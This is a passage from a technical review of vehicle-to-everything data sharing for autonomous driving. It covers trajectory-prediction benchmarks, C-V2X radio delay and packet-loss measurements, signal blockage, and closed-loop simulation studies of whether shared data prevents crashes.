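| DenseTNT | 1.23 m | 1.20 m | 1.32 m | 1.26 m |
| HDGT | 0.91 m | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 0.94 m |
| V2X-Graph | 0.90 m | 0.77 m | 0.80 m | 0.72 m |

DenseTNT and HDGT treated each shared track as an additional road user, so the same vehicle could appear two or three times. That probably explains why sharing improved their predictions only slightly or made them worse. V2X-Graph improved slightly more with tracks from a second car than with tracks from the roadside, perhaps because the second car supplied about twice as many per scene.

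V2X-Graph tolerated late data well. On V2X-Seq, Ruan and colleagues simulated delay by dropping the latest roadside measurements and filling in the missing positions. A 100-millisecond delay left the average error almost unchanged, and a 200-millisecond delay raised it from 1.05 to 1.08 metres, still below the 1.16 metres from the car's data alone. With half of the roadside data missing at random, the error was 1.10 metres. I2XTraj, the roadside forecaster in the previous section, was more sensitive, probably because it relies entirely on roadside data, while V2X-Graph also has the car's own up-to-date tracks.

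### Sharing sensor features

In V2X-Graph, the receiving car computes features from ordinary object lists. In true feature sharing, the sender computes the features, and one network then detects vehicles and forecasts their paths. Wang and colleagues describe a design of this kind, tested on a newer dataset called V2XPnP-Seq. Each vehicle condenses several moments of sensor data into one set of features and sends it once, so the receiver gets some history without a long stream of messages.

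It is unclear how these systems compare with track sharing. Wan, Keen and Vinel note in *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) that V2XPnP, the system most comparable to theirs, has no public code and no results on V2X-Seq. Their own prototype shares compressed lidar data. Sharing improved its forecasts, and compression cut the bandwidth by a factor of about 34 while keeping this benefit.

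### Late fusion: sharing finished predictions

A car can also forecast the paths of the vehicles it sees and broadcast only the forecasts. Abdel Madjid, Mebrahtu and colleagues (2026) designed such a system in *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion*, with messages of at most 1,500 bytes sent ten times a second. Cars can use different prediction models, because the messages contain only positions, times and an estimate of the uncertainty at each point.

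The receiving car first removes the part of each forecast that is already in the past. If a 2-second forecast is 0.3 seconds old, 1.7 seconds remain, and the first remaining point becomes the estimated current position of the forecast vehicle. The car then matches these positions with the vehicles it is tracking and sorts the forecasts into two groups.

For a vehicle it can see, the car uses the shared forecast only if its own track of that vehicle has become uncertain, for instance after several missed detections in a row. It then corrects its own forecast by fitting a smooth curve to the differences between the two forecasts, giving less weight to uncertain points. For a vehicle it cannot see, the car builds the path entirely from the shared forecasts. Each car broadcasts only its own original forecasts, never the combined ones, to avoid the double counting described earlier.

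The researchers tested the system on two simulated datasets and on V2V4Real, which two cars recorded on real city roads and motorways. Their miss rate differs from the usual one. It is the share of vehicles for which the car has no forecast at all. Their main score, the success rate, is the share of all vehicles whose forecast ends within 0.5 metres of the true position. The results on the V2V4Real test data, with a real detector and a 2-second forecast, were:

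| | No forecast, car alone | No forecast, with sharing | Success rate, car alone | Success rate, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 54.4% | 52.8% | 24.9% | 26.6% |
| Vehicle 2 | 45.1% | 43.4% | 37.8% | 39.0% |

The gains are consistent but small, and delays and lost messages reduced them only slightly. When a simulated radio delayed 1,000-byte messages by a median of about 43 milliseconds and lost about one in ten large messages, Vehicle 1's gain in success rate fell from 1.7 to 1.6 points.

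Wan and colleagues compared the stages on V2X-Seq and found that combining predictions gave worse results than combining detections or tracks. The V2V4Real results are consistent with this, because they compare shared predictions only with no sharing. A likely weakness of combining predictions is that a finished prediction leaves out the evidence behind it. In the van example from the first section, suppose one car predicts that the van will brake and end 17.5 metres ahead, and another predicts that it will drive through and end 30 metres ahead. An equal blend puts the van at about 24 metres, which is unlikely under either prediction. A single predictor given both cars' tracks could have weighed the evidence for braking and kept the two outcomes separate.

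### Benchmark scores from 2023 to 2026

Average errors on V2X-Seq have fallen by more than half since the first live-sharing results. The score for Co-MTP, which combines past tracks with forecasts from the roadside, comes from the comparison by Kong and colleagues. The other scores come from the papers that introduced each method:

| Method, with live roadside data | Average error | Final error | Miss rate |
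|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT with spliced tracks (2023) | 1.27 m | 2.36 m | 35% |
| V2X-Graph | 1.05 m | 1.79 m | 25% |
| CoPAD (2025) | 1.24 m | 2.00 m | 29% |
| Co-MTP (2025) | 0.76 m | 1.15 m | 16% |
| V2X-RECT (2025) | 0.53 m | 0.80 m | 9% |

Most of this progress probably comes from better predictors. The evidence is clearest on V2X-Traj, where Kong and colleagues also tested V2X-RECT without shared data. Its average error was 0.41 metres, less than half of V2X-Graph's 0.90. Adding the second car's tracks reduced it only to 0.38, and adding the roadside's tracks only to 0.39. The second car's tracks reduced the final error more, from 0.52 to 0.41 metres. That 21% reduction is similar to V2X-Graph's 19%, but it amounts to 11 centimetres instead of 30.

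One V2X-RECT result needs replication. Kong and colleagues sorted V2X-Seq scenes into six groups by number of road users, from fewer than 190 to more than 590, and the groups' average errors were within a millimetre of one another. Errors on different real scenes would normally vary more than that with any predictor.

Comparisons between papers are also less reliable than they look, because researchers retrain the older predictors and get different results. HiVT shows the problem:

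| Source of the HiVT scores | Car only | With live roadside tracks | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 1.55 m | 1.27 m | 18% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 1.28 m | 1.12 m | 13% |
| Wu and colleagues | 1.43 m | 1.29 m | 10% |
| Kong and colleagues | 1.34 m | 1.28 m | 4% |

The car-only model that Ruan and colleagues trained, a larger version of HiVT, matches the live-sharing result that Kong and colleagues list, so choosing a different baseline can change the score as much as adding shared data does. The miss rate barely changed in any of the four comparisons. Kong and colleagues also give I2XTraj a miss rate of 13%, while its own paper reports 23% for a single target. The safest evidence comes from testing the same model with and without shared data in one paper. CoPAD's average error was 1.42 metres alone and 1.24 metres with roadside data. When Wu and colleagues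 replaced its Kalman filter with a simple merging of features from the two tracks, the error rose to 1.48 or 1.49 metres, worse than with no sharing.

### What the scores leave out

The original V2X-Seq forecasting test assumes that roadside data arrives instantly. Wu et al. and Kong et al. list delay or misaligned timing as future work. Delay tests on V2X-Graph and late fusion suggest that modest delays do little harm, but both use assumed delays rather than measured ones, which the next section covers.

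The data are also more compatible than they would be on ordinary roads. For V2X-Traj, the researchers installed four to six pairs of lidars and cameras at each intersection, enough to cover it completely, and equipped their self-driving cars with a standard set of sensors. A car in everyday use would receive data from roadside units and vehicles of many makes, with different blind spots and position errors. Late fusion across different predictors worked in simulation, but the V2V4Real test used the same type of predictor in both cars.

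The largest omission is vehicles that the ego car never detected. For V2X-Traj, Ruan and colleagues scored the ego car's recorded tracks for interesting behaviour, such as turning or braking, and kept scenes with high-scoring tracks. An undetected vehicle had no such track, so it was unlikely to become the target. The comparisons on V2X-Seq have a similar limit, because a car-only predictor can forecast only vehicles in its own data. The forecasting gains therefore mostly measure how well shared data fills gaps in partly visible tracks and adds information about surrounding traffic. They don't measure the benefit for a car hidden behind a building, for which the ego car alone could make no forecast.

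Wan and colleagues propose scoring vehicles separately by how visible they are to the ego car. Abdel Madjid and colleagues report separate errors for vehicles that only other cars can see, but only in simulated traffic. In DeepAccident, a dataset of collision scenarios, the average error for these hidden vehicles was 0.95 to 1.13 metres over 2 seconds, depending on which of four cars received the forecasts. The error for all vehicles was 1.04 to 1.08 metres, so once another car reported a hidden vehicle, its path was about as predictable as any other. The error at the end of the forecast was still 2.2 to 2.7 metres, enough for a forecast to place a vehicle in the wrong lane or on the wrong side of a stop line.

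Finding the hidden vehicles is harder. In DeepAccident, blocked views left each car without a forecast for 13–15% of road users, and sharing supplied forecasts for only 7–9% of those. In OPV2V, a simulated dataset with up to seven connected cars, blocked views cut one car's success rate from 55.2% to 36.5%. Forecasts from six other cars raised it to 39.1%, recovering about a seventh of the loss. In V2V4Real, which was recorded on real roads, sharing supplied forecasts for 3–4% of the vehicles the receiving car had missed.

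These shares are far below the onlooker formula's estimates because the formula starts from onlookers who can see the hidden vehicle. V2V4Real had only one other car, and the same obstacle may often have blocked its view. Some vehicles were also missing because the detector, which was the same in both cars, failed to recognise them. Sharing recovered 2–12% of the vehicles that were geometrically hidden from view. A roadside sensor that overlooks the whole intersection should do better, judging by the V2X-Seq tracking scores.

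## Radio measurements: how much data arrives, and how late

The tests on recorded traffic either assumed that shared data arrived instantly or added a delay the researchers chose. In *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured the delay on real radios. They fitted three cars and one roadside unit with lidar and commercial C-V2X radios, then recorded the sensor data and the radios' performance together.

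### Three cars and a roadside unit on one channel

The dataset has 24 scenes: 16 at intersections, four on motorway ramps and four in car parks. The cars also carried cameras and satellite positioning accurate to centimetres, and the roadside lidar sat on a traffic-light pole. The drivers started from different places and timed their routes to meet in ordinary traffic. The recordings contain about 59,000 lidar frames, taken ten times a second, with 344,000 labelled outlines of cars. Each radio sent test data to the other three at 5 megabits per second, and software logged throughput, loss and delay.

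Wu and colleagues then trained six feature-sharing networks on the recordings. They split the data each network shares per frame into 2,100-byte pieces and sent one piece per millisecond over the radio. They scored each network twice, first as if the data arrived instantly and then with the delay C-V2X would cause. Simulation software applied the delay, so no car drove on the late data.

The score is mean average precision, which rewards finding the vehicles and penalises false detections. It runs from 0 to 1. A detection counts only if its outline overlaps the true one enough. The measure of overlap is the area the two outlines share divided by the area they cover together, and the table uses a lenient limit of 0.3. The ego car receives data from the other two cars and the roadside unit:

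| Network | Data per frame | Time to send | Score, unlimited link | Score, C-V2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107 s | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| CoBEVT | 1.5 MB | 12.4 s | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| V2VAM | 1.27 MB | 11.3 s | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| ERMVP | 1.04 MB | 5.2 s | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| V2X-ViT | 1.01 MB | 10.0 s | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Even with a single sender, V2VNet needed 64 seconds for one frame. CoSDH, the leanest of the six, needed 0.3 seconds.

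Wu and colleagues report that radio limits lowered accuracy by up to 49%. This matches the 49-point drop in V2VNet's score, from 0.81 to 0.32, which is a loss of 60% of the original score. With an overlap limit of 0.5, V2VNet's score fell further, from 0.75 to 0.23.

CoSDH's data for one sender fills 29 pieces, which would take 29 milliseconds to send on a free channel but took ten times as long. The sizes and times for all six networks imply effective rates of 0.6 to 2.2 megabits per second.

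### Why more senders can make detection worse

Each extra sender adds a viewpoint, which raises the score on an unlimited link, but on a real channel the senders also compete for airtime. With one other car sending, V2X-ViT's data took 1.3 seconds to arrive. Two cars sent twice as much data, which took 7.0 seconds. The second car raised the score by 0.14 on the unlimited link but by only 0.07 over C-V2X.

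With all three senders, the delay outweighed the benefit of the extra view for V2VNet. It scored 0.32 over C-V2X, below the 0.34 to 0.38 that a single car scored using a standard detector without sharing. With the roadside unit alone, V2VNet scored 0.43. Late data shows vehicles where they used to be, so the network may report a vehicle at its old position and miss it at its new one.

When the roadside unit joined two other cars in sending data, the C-V2X scores of CoBEVT, V2VAM and CoSDH still rose, but only by 0.01 or 0.02. CoSDH's score may be too high, because its sending times, like ERMVP's, grow in exact proportion to the data, at 1.6 megabits per second. This suggests that the researchers calculated them from one fixed rate. V2X-ViT's data from three senders arrived at about half that rate. At the slower rate, CoSDH's sending time would be about 1.8 seconds instead of 0.9.

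### How far a car moves before the data arrives

A car at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) covers 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds. The table also gives the overlap between the outline of a 4.5-metre car in the late data and its true outline. The last column assumes the receiver moves the car's outline forward at the reported speed, but the car began braking at 4 metres per second squared just after the measurement.

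| Delay | Distance moved | Overlap if uncorrected | Error after correcting for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 1.4 m | 0.53 | 0.02 m |
| 300 ms (CoSDH, one sender) | 4.2 m | 0.03 | 0.2 m |
| 0.9 s (CoSDH, three senders) | 12.6 m | 0 | 1.6 m |
| 2 s | 28 m | 0 | 8 m |

Correcting for speed removes most of the error at a delay of 300 milliseconds, but at 2 seconds the remaining error is nearly two car lengths. The correction is easy with an object list, which gives each vehicle's speed and the time of measurement. Features don't list these values, so a network has to learn how to shift them.

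*Fresh, Not Full* (Yang, Xu and Yang, 2026) measured the effect of delay by replaying part of the CooperScene data with CoSDH's messages eight frames late. The score, here out of 100 and with an overlap limit of 0.5 seen from above, fell from 70 to 54. In one scene, a vehicle moved 5.6 metres in 0.8 seconds, and the network missed it and reported a nonexistent vehicle behind it. On a stricter measure, a one-frame delay caused about half the loss of an eight-frame delay. This may be because, according to the table, uncorrected data about a car moving at 14 metres per second is already too old after 57 milliseconds at an overlap limit of 0.7.

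The proposed remedy is to send less data, sooner. The sender keeps a copy of what the receiver holds and transmits only the parts of the feature map that have changed most. These updates used 6% of the bytes, arrived within the frame they described and recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy. The common method of sending the parts where the detector is most confident recovered less than 5%. The detector may be confident about a stopped car, for example, but the old message already shows that car in the right place.

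The method works only if the sender knows exactly what data the receiver has. In the replay, the sender's and receiver's copies always matched because the software calculated every arrival time from the message size. On a real link, the copies would differ if an update were lost without the sender knowing.

### Forecasts that leave out the radio

UC Riverside's *CooperScene* page also lists scores for two systems that detect vehicles from shared features and then forecast their paths. The errors are in metres, for the best predicted path:

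| System | Data from | Average error, 1 s | Average error, 3 s | Average error, 5 s | Final error, 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | Car alone | 0.49 | 2.16 | 4.45 | 10.64 |
| V2VNet | One other car | 0.54 | 1.56 | 3.56 | 9.17 |
| V2VNet | Two other cars | 0.76 | 1.38 | 2.91 | 7.37 |
| CMP | Car alone | 0.39 | 0.84 | 1.40 | 3.07 |
| CMP | One other car | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.64 | 3.74 |
| CMP | Two other cars | 0.32 | 0.73 | 1.29 | 2.97 |

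Wu and colleagues conclude that cooperation improves forecasts overall, especially longer ones. Their results support this for V2VNet, whose 5-second average error fell by 35% with two other cars, although its 1-second error rose by 55%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the extra data disrupts how features are merged for short forecasts. For CMP, one other car made every score worse, raising the 5-second average error by 17%, and two other cars cut it by only 8%. CMP alone still outperformed V2VNet with two other cars.

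None of these figures accounts for radio limits. CMP builds on CoBEVT's features, which take 9 seconds to arrive when two other cars share them, so a 5-second forecast would be out of date before its input arrived. The gains therefore show what shared features could add on a much faster link.

### How much room the standard messages need

The standard messages are far smaller. Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication*, give the size of a signed status message as 139 bytes, or 301 when it includes the sender's full security certificate, as every fifth message does. Only 39 of those bytes describe the vehicle. The table assumes ten messages or frames a second:

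| What one sender transmits | Size | Data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Status message | 139 or 301 bytes | 14 kbit/s |
| Sensor-sharing message, 20 objects | 400–550 bytes | 33 kbit/s |
| Sensor-sharing message, 81 objects | About 3,300 bytes | 264 kbit/s |
| CoSDH features | 59,500 bytes | 4,760 kbit/s |
| V2VNet features | 10 million bytes | 800,000 kbit/s |

The third row, from a Dresden test bed described in *VALISENS* (2025), works out to about 41 bytes per object, three times the 13 bytes for basic information. Real messages can therefore be much larger than the minimum. The object lists from V2X-Seq's roadside sensors take 26 kilobits per second, close to the second row.

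Under US rules, a 20-megahertz C-V2X channel can carry at most 2,481 bytes per millisecond, or 19.8 megabits per second. V2VNet's features would need 40 such channels for a single sender. CoSDH's features would fit in one channel in theory, but they need three times the 1.6 megabits per second that Yang and colleagues derive from CooperScene. One likely reason that figure is so far below the channel's maximum is that the rules limit how much of the channel one sender may occupy. For status messages, the limit is 8% when the channel is quiet and 1.5% when it is busy.

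Only one radio per intersection sends SPaT messages, so Abrar and colleagues expect them to add far less load than status messages. Even if each one took 1,000 bytes, ten a second would use 80 kilobits per second, or 0.4% of the channel's peak data rate. SPaT messages also tolerate delay best, because they give the end of a phase as a clock time. A late message does harm mainly when the controller has just changed its plan, for example by ending a green early.

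Status messages are more urgent, and the American standard requires delivery within 100 milliseconds. In Abrar and colleagues' simulation of a city intersection, delivery took 52 milliseconds on average, and 95% of the messages that arrived did so within 98 milliseconds. Most of the average delay was spent waiting for a transmission slot. Each radio reserves one every 100 milliseconds, so a message that is ready at a random moment waits about 50 milliseconds on average.

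Many senders can still fill the channel. In a simulation with a clear view and up to 30 vehicles per kilometre, more than 90% of status messages arrived from as far as about 450 metres away. At 40 or more vehicles per kilometre, delivery was below 90% at every distance. The simulation left out retransmissions and a mechanism for breaking up repeated message collisions, so real radios may do better.

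Quantum computers could eventually forge the signatures now used on messages, and replacing those signatures may make delivery less reliable. The only replacement that fits the American rules increases a status message to between 741 and 1,735 bytes, which cut delivery from 95% to 80% at 20 vehicles per kilometre.

Sensor-sharing messages need similar limits. Todisco and colleagues simulated a crowded motorway with 150 vehicles per kilometre, all sharing detections over the newer 5G version of C-V2X. Listing every object ten times a second delivered the most useful information close to the sender, but reception fell fastest with distance. Sending at most 400 bytes five times a second, with the nearest objects listed first, gave steadier results at longer range.

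### Distance and lost messages

Range is seldom the problem when radios have a clear view of each other. The Dresden radios reached more than a kilometre, with a one-way delay of 3 milliseconds on average and 5 at most. *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test that lost 9% of 6,000 sensor-sharing messages, with losses rising sharply beyond 300 metres. Detecting the objects took longer than sending the messages. The whole process took more than 200 milliseconds, which was too slow for even five messages a second.

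Losses were higher in CooperScene. Wu and colleagues reduced the shared data to the lidar points on vehicles, which brought it below the channel's capacity, but the radio still lost about 38% of packets and took about 31 milliseconds to deliver the rest. Packet loss affects large messages most. If each of CoSDH's 29 pieces had a 38% chance of being lost, and nobody resent them, all 29 would arrive about once in a million attempts. An object list that fits in one packet would arrive 62% of the time, and three in a row would be lost about 5% of the time. These estimates assume independent losses, but real losses often come in bursts.

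The onlooker formula also overstates the chance of a report, because it counts every message as received. With 20% of vehicles equipped and five onlookers, the chance falls from 67% to 48% if only 62% of messages arrive. Repeated messages and extra onlookers recover part of this loss. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve*, simulated a motorway with half the vehicles equipped. Only 35% of messages arrived from 500 metres away, but about 3.4 vehicles reported each object, so the losses cut the share of vehicles the ego car knew about by only about 8% at that distance. However, when the positions in the extra reports are noisy, the software may fail to match them and create ghost vehicles.

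### Corners and trucks

Buildings that hide a vehicle also weaken its radio signal. Every 10 decibels of loss means a tenfold drop in power. By the standard formulas that Abrar and colleagues used, a signal from 100 metres away loses about 29 decibels more when buildings block the direct path, so it arrives with roughly one seven-hundredth of the power of an unblocked signal. In their simulation, blocked links did not reach 90% delivery at any distance, even in light traffic.

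*Channel Measurements and Modeling based on Composite Environmental Factor* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports radio measurements, at a frequency close to the V2X band, between two cars with roof antennas driving through three intersections in Changsha, China. The received power dropped once one car had turned into a side street. Even with a clear view between the cars, the signal weakened more than a standard model predicts, and the mismatch grew with distance. Simulations that rely on that model may overestimate signal strength on streets lined with tall buildings.

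A truck has a similar effect. Li and Sun (2023), in *NLOS Dies Twice*, calculate the loss from how far the truck rises above the straight line between the two antennas:

v = h × √((1/λ) × (1/d<sub>1</sub> + 1/d<sub>2</sub>))

loss = 6.9 + 20 log<sub>10</sub>(√((v − 0.1)² + 1) + v − 0.1)

Here *h* is the truck's height above the line between the antennas, *λ* is the wavelength (about 5 centimetres), and *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are the distances from the truck to each antenna. For a 4-metre truck midway between two cars that are 40 metres apart, with antennas 1.5 metres high, the loss is about 24 decibels. Li and Sun give a typical loss of 15 to 25 decibels per large vehicle, and say that one such vehicle can cut the effective range from 100 metres to 50.

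Radio waves bend and reflect around obstacles far better than light does, so a hidden vehicle's status message may reach a car whose cameras can't see that vehicle. But the obstacle can also block the message. A roadside unit at the intersection usually has a clear path down both streets, so it is the better source at blocked corners.

In Li and Sun's simulation, the ego car has a clear link to a helpful vehicle at first, but tall vehicles block most of that vehicle's packets as the ego car nears the intersection. They propose relaying the data through a third vehicle with a clear path to both. If each hop adds an average wait of 52 milliseconds for a transmission slot, the relayed report is about 100 milliseconds old when it arrives, and the hidden car has moved 1.4 metres in that time.

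## Simulated and test-track driving: whether shared data prevents crashes

A message about a hidden vehicle prevents a crash only if it arrives in time and the car brakes or steers because of it. Tests on recorded traffic, called open-loop tests, cannot show whether a message would have prevented a crash, because the recording stays the same whatever the car decides. In a closed-loop test, the car's commands move it through a simulator or along a real road, so its decisions affect what happens next.

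### Why a better score need not mean safer driving

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the open-loop and closed-loop scores of seven driving systems. The open-loop score was the distance between the path a system planned for its own car and the reference path in the test data. The closed-loop score came from the CARLA driving simulator. The rank correlation between the two was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. With only seven systems, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. UniAD had the smallest path error but the second-worst driving score.

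One reason is that small errors build up when the car acts on them, since each one changes the position from which it plans its next move. The average error can also fall while the forecast that matters gets worse. Suppose a new predictor is 0.1 metres more accurate for 99 vehicles and 5 metres less accurate for the hundredth, which is about to cross the self-driving car's path. The average error falls by about 0.05 metres, but the self-driving car may crash.

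Collision counts, where researchers report them, are better evidence on safety than closed-loop driving scores. The usual score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 60, the same as a car that gets stuck after 60% of the route without hitting anything. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes a case where two parked cars left too little room to pass. A system that scraped through averaged 52.2, while those that stopped averaged 37.8 to 40.6.

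### Coopernaut: three staged blind spots

*COOPERNAUT* (Cui, Qiu et al., 2022), an early closed-loop study, tests driving in three dangerous situations in the CARLA simulator. The ego car overtakes a truck that hides oncoming traffic, turns left across a lane that another truck hides, or enters an intersection while a vehicle behind a queue runs a red light. The vehicle on a collision course has no radio, but up to three other nearby cars send the ego car features from their lidar scans.

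The researchers tested 27 variants of each situation and repeated the tests three times. A trip succeeded if the car arrived in time without a collision:

| Situation | Collisions, car alone | Collisions, with sharing | Success, car alone | Success, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 35.8% | 4.5% | 45.3% | 90.5% |
| Left turn | 55.6% | 18.1% | 40.3% | 80.7% |
| Red-light runner | 51.4% | 17.7% | 47.3% | 80.7% |

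In Cui and colleagues' system, each sender transmits 128 points with 131 numbers each, ten times a second. They give the data rate for this as 5.1 megabits per second, below the 7.2 they measured on C-V2X radios in moving cars, but three senders would need about 15. The simulation dropped up to 5% of packets and did not model transmission delay.

The car without messages was also a weak baseline. It often drove straight on towards its destination, even when the truck could be hiding another vehicle. All versions learned by imitating a simulated expert that had the lidar data of every nearby vehicle. This expert had no reason to slow down beside a truck when the lane hidden behind it was empty, so the single-car version probably had few examples of caution to copy. The single-car version drove more slowly and reacted better in denser traffic.

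### UniV2X and the gap between path error and driving

UniV2X, a feature-sharing system, was originally tested on recorded traffic. *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retrained it for a closed-loop test called V2XBench and compared it with two other systems and the paper's own, AURORA. V2XBench covers 38 kinds of dangerous situation in the CARLA simulator, with trucks and vans placed to block the view and pedestrians and cyclists who cross without warning. One of the other two systems was UniMM-V2X, which Song, Xia and colleagues (*UniMM-V2X*) designed because they thought earlier work had neglected the link between shared perception and planning.

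| System | Roadside data per second | Path error (open-loop) | Route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA without sharing | None | 1.63 m | 93.8% | 52.1 |
| UniV2X | 32 Mbit | 2.19 m | 86.8% | 33.8 |
| UniMM-V2X | 37 Mbit | 1.03 m | 87.3% | 49.3 |
| CoDriving | 992 Mbit | 1.38 m | 91.2% | 56.8 |
| AURORA | 39 Mbit | 1.60 m | 98.2% | 76.0 |

Roadside data raised AURORA's driving score by 24 points but cut its path error by only 2%. UniMM-V2X had by far the smallest path error, so it would have ranked first in an open-loop test, but it drove slightly worse than AURORA did without messages.

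The 24 points also depend on AURORA's planner. When Xu and colleagues kept the roadside data but swapped in a simpler planning network, the score fell to 57.0, only 5 points above the version without sharing. Their main results don't include collision counts for the closed-loop drives. The simulated roads also favour data sharing, with roadside units about every 80 metres, at every intersection and near the spot where each staged hazard begins. AURORA's data rate, which Xu and colleagues describe as low, is 39 megabits per second, about twice the peak capacity of a 20-megahertz C-V2X channel.

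### A car without a radio that beats most of those with one

Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, ran nine systems on the same 85 routes of another CARLA-based test, V2Xverse. These are six of the results:

| System | What it receives | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions per km | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Nothing | 66.7 | 2.71 | 2.88 |
| CoDriving | Nothing | 55.8 | 3.99 | 11.54 |
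| CoDriving | Features | 59.1 | 4.21 | 9.11 |
| CoDriving | Object lists | 63.2 | 2.85 | 8.15 |
| CoSel's planner alone | Nothing | 57.6 | 5.12 | 2.39 |
| CoSel | Object lists | 70.7 | 3.04 | 1.45 |

TCP, which uses only the car's own sensors, outscored every sharing system except CoSel, but it got stuck or ran out of time on 41 of the 85 routes, compared with 18 for CoSel. CoDriving performed better with object lists than with features, even though object lists use far less bandwidth.

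Li, Que and colleagues offer an explanation for the weak results of systems that learn to use shared data by imitating an expert driver. They examined 7,158 causes of the expert's braking in V2Xverse's training data. The car's own sensors could detect 97.7% of them, and none was a road user ahead that only the roadside unit could see. A network that copies this expert therefore gets no examples of braking for a hidden hazard.

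CoSel therefore keeps shared data out of the planner:

1. The planner uses the car's own cameras to propose many combinations of path and speed, and picks one.
2. A separate predictor takes the objects that the car, the roadside unit and other connected cars have detected. For each object, it estimates the probability that the object exists and forecasts six possible paths over 4 seconds.
3. For each of the planner's proposals, the software calculates the probability of avoiding a collision.
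4. If the planner's choice has at least a 70% chance of being safe, the car carries it out. Otherwise the car takes the closest proposal that passes.

The calculation in the third step multiplies one factor for each object *i*:

P = ∏<sub>i</sub> [(1 − e<sub>i</sub>) + e<sub>i</sub> × c<sub>i</sub>]

Here *e* is the probability that the object exists, and *c* is the total probability of its forecast paths that miss the car. Suppose the roadside unit reports a hidden van with *e* = 0.9, and 60% of its forecast probability crosses the car's planned path. The chance of safety is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, so the software rejects the plan. If a slower plan conflicts with only 10% of the forecast, the chance of safety is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, and the car follows that plan.

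This design separates the effect of the radio from that of the safety check. With only the car's own detections, the check raised the planner's score from 57.6 to 62.9. Adding roadside detections raised it to 70.7, so about 40% of the total gain came from the check alone. The researchers ran each system once, and their 95% confidence interval for the roadside gain is 0.3 to 15.5 points. Better forecasts improved driving in this test. The score fell from 70.7 to 66.5 when constant-speed forecasts replaced the learned predictor.

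The roadside unit mostly warned the car earlier about road users it would have detected anyway. In 303 episodes, a road user that only the roadside unit reported made the planner's choice too risky. In 73% of these episodes, the car's own detections confirmed the conflict within 6 seconds, typically 1.4 seconds later. At 10 metres per second, the earlier warning gives the car 14 more metres in which to stop. Some of the other 27% may have been false alarms.

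V2Xverse's ordinary routes seldom test this advantage, because the car is typically 35 metres from the crossing point when a pedestrian starts walking towards its path. Li, Que and colleagues therefore staged 72 shorter scenarios in which the distance is 12 metres. CoSel collided in 17 of them and CoDriving in 19. The researchers then deleted every pedestrian from the car's own camera and lidar data, so only the roadside unit could detect them. CoSel collided in 19 scenarios with roadside data and in 51 without it.

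The drop from 51 to 19 exaggerates the benefit at a real blind spot, because the pedestrian in the altered scenarios stays invisible to the car until the end. At a real blind spot, a hidden pedestrian becomes visible when they step out. The figures show how well roadside data can replace failed sensors.

### Several connected cars at once

*MDrive* (Coscoy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests cars in 225 closed-loop scenarios built from American crash statistics and real V2X recordings. Cars that cooperated generally did better than cars on their own, but sharing detections did not always improve planning, and negotiation between cars made driving worse in dense traffic. In *CoLMIN*'s tests (2026), the system with the best safety score had yielding rules so conservative that all the vehicles stalled.

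Li, Que and colleagues also ran CoSel on these scenarios. In one group, 21 of 175 connected cars hit another vehicle when they received no messages from each other, compared with 8 when they received messages. The messages included planned paths and an agreed order of priority as well as detected objects, so the result does not show which kind of information prevented the collisions.

### Traffic-light data and intended manoeuvres

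None of these closed-loop results measures the value of SPaT messages. CoSel's predictor does not use traffic lights. AURORA gets no message from the signal controller, and its roadside cameras only help it detect the lamps.

The simulation at Ford's Chinese subsidiary did include SPaT data, along with MAP and status messages, and Li and colleagues sent them over real C-V2X radios. Software created the traffic and the messages. A roadside unit broadcast the messages, and a receiver of the kind fitted in cars passed them to the driving software. A filter used the status messages to forecast the other vehicles' movements, and a neural network trained by trial and error then chose the simulated car's actions. The researchers describe its driving as close to that of an experienced driver who anticipates changes. The test shows that driving software can receive traffic-light data by radio and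 act on it, but a description of driving style does not measure how many crashes the data prevented.

A car can also broadcast what it intends to do. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) simulates a motorway with three lanes in each direction. A car planning a lane change sends a request to a car in the next lane to make room. If the second car accepts, it brakes at 2 metres per second squared for one second and then holds its speed, which adds about 9 metres of space after 5 seconds. Before sending the request, the first car must predict whether the plan will work.

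In one version, the cars forecast each other's movements by assuming constant speed. In the other, they used each other's planned paths. The table shows the share of coordinated lane changes that succeeded:

| Vehicles per km in each lane | Constant-speed forecast | Shared plans |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 57% | 85% |
| 25 | 41% | 79% |
| 15, with a stopped vehicle in the right lane | 55% | 85% |
| 25, with a stopped vehicle in the right lane | 47% | 79% |

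In the denser traffic without the stopped vehicle, failures fell from 5.2 to 1.6 per vehicle per hour. A failure means that a car abandoned the lane change or took too long to complete it, so the study did not measure crashes.

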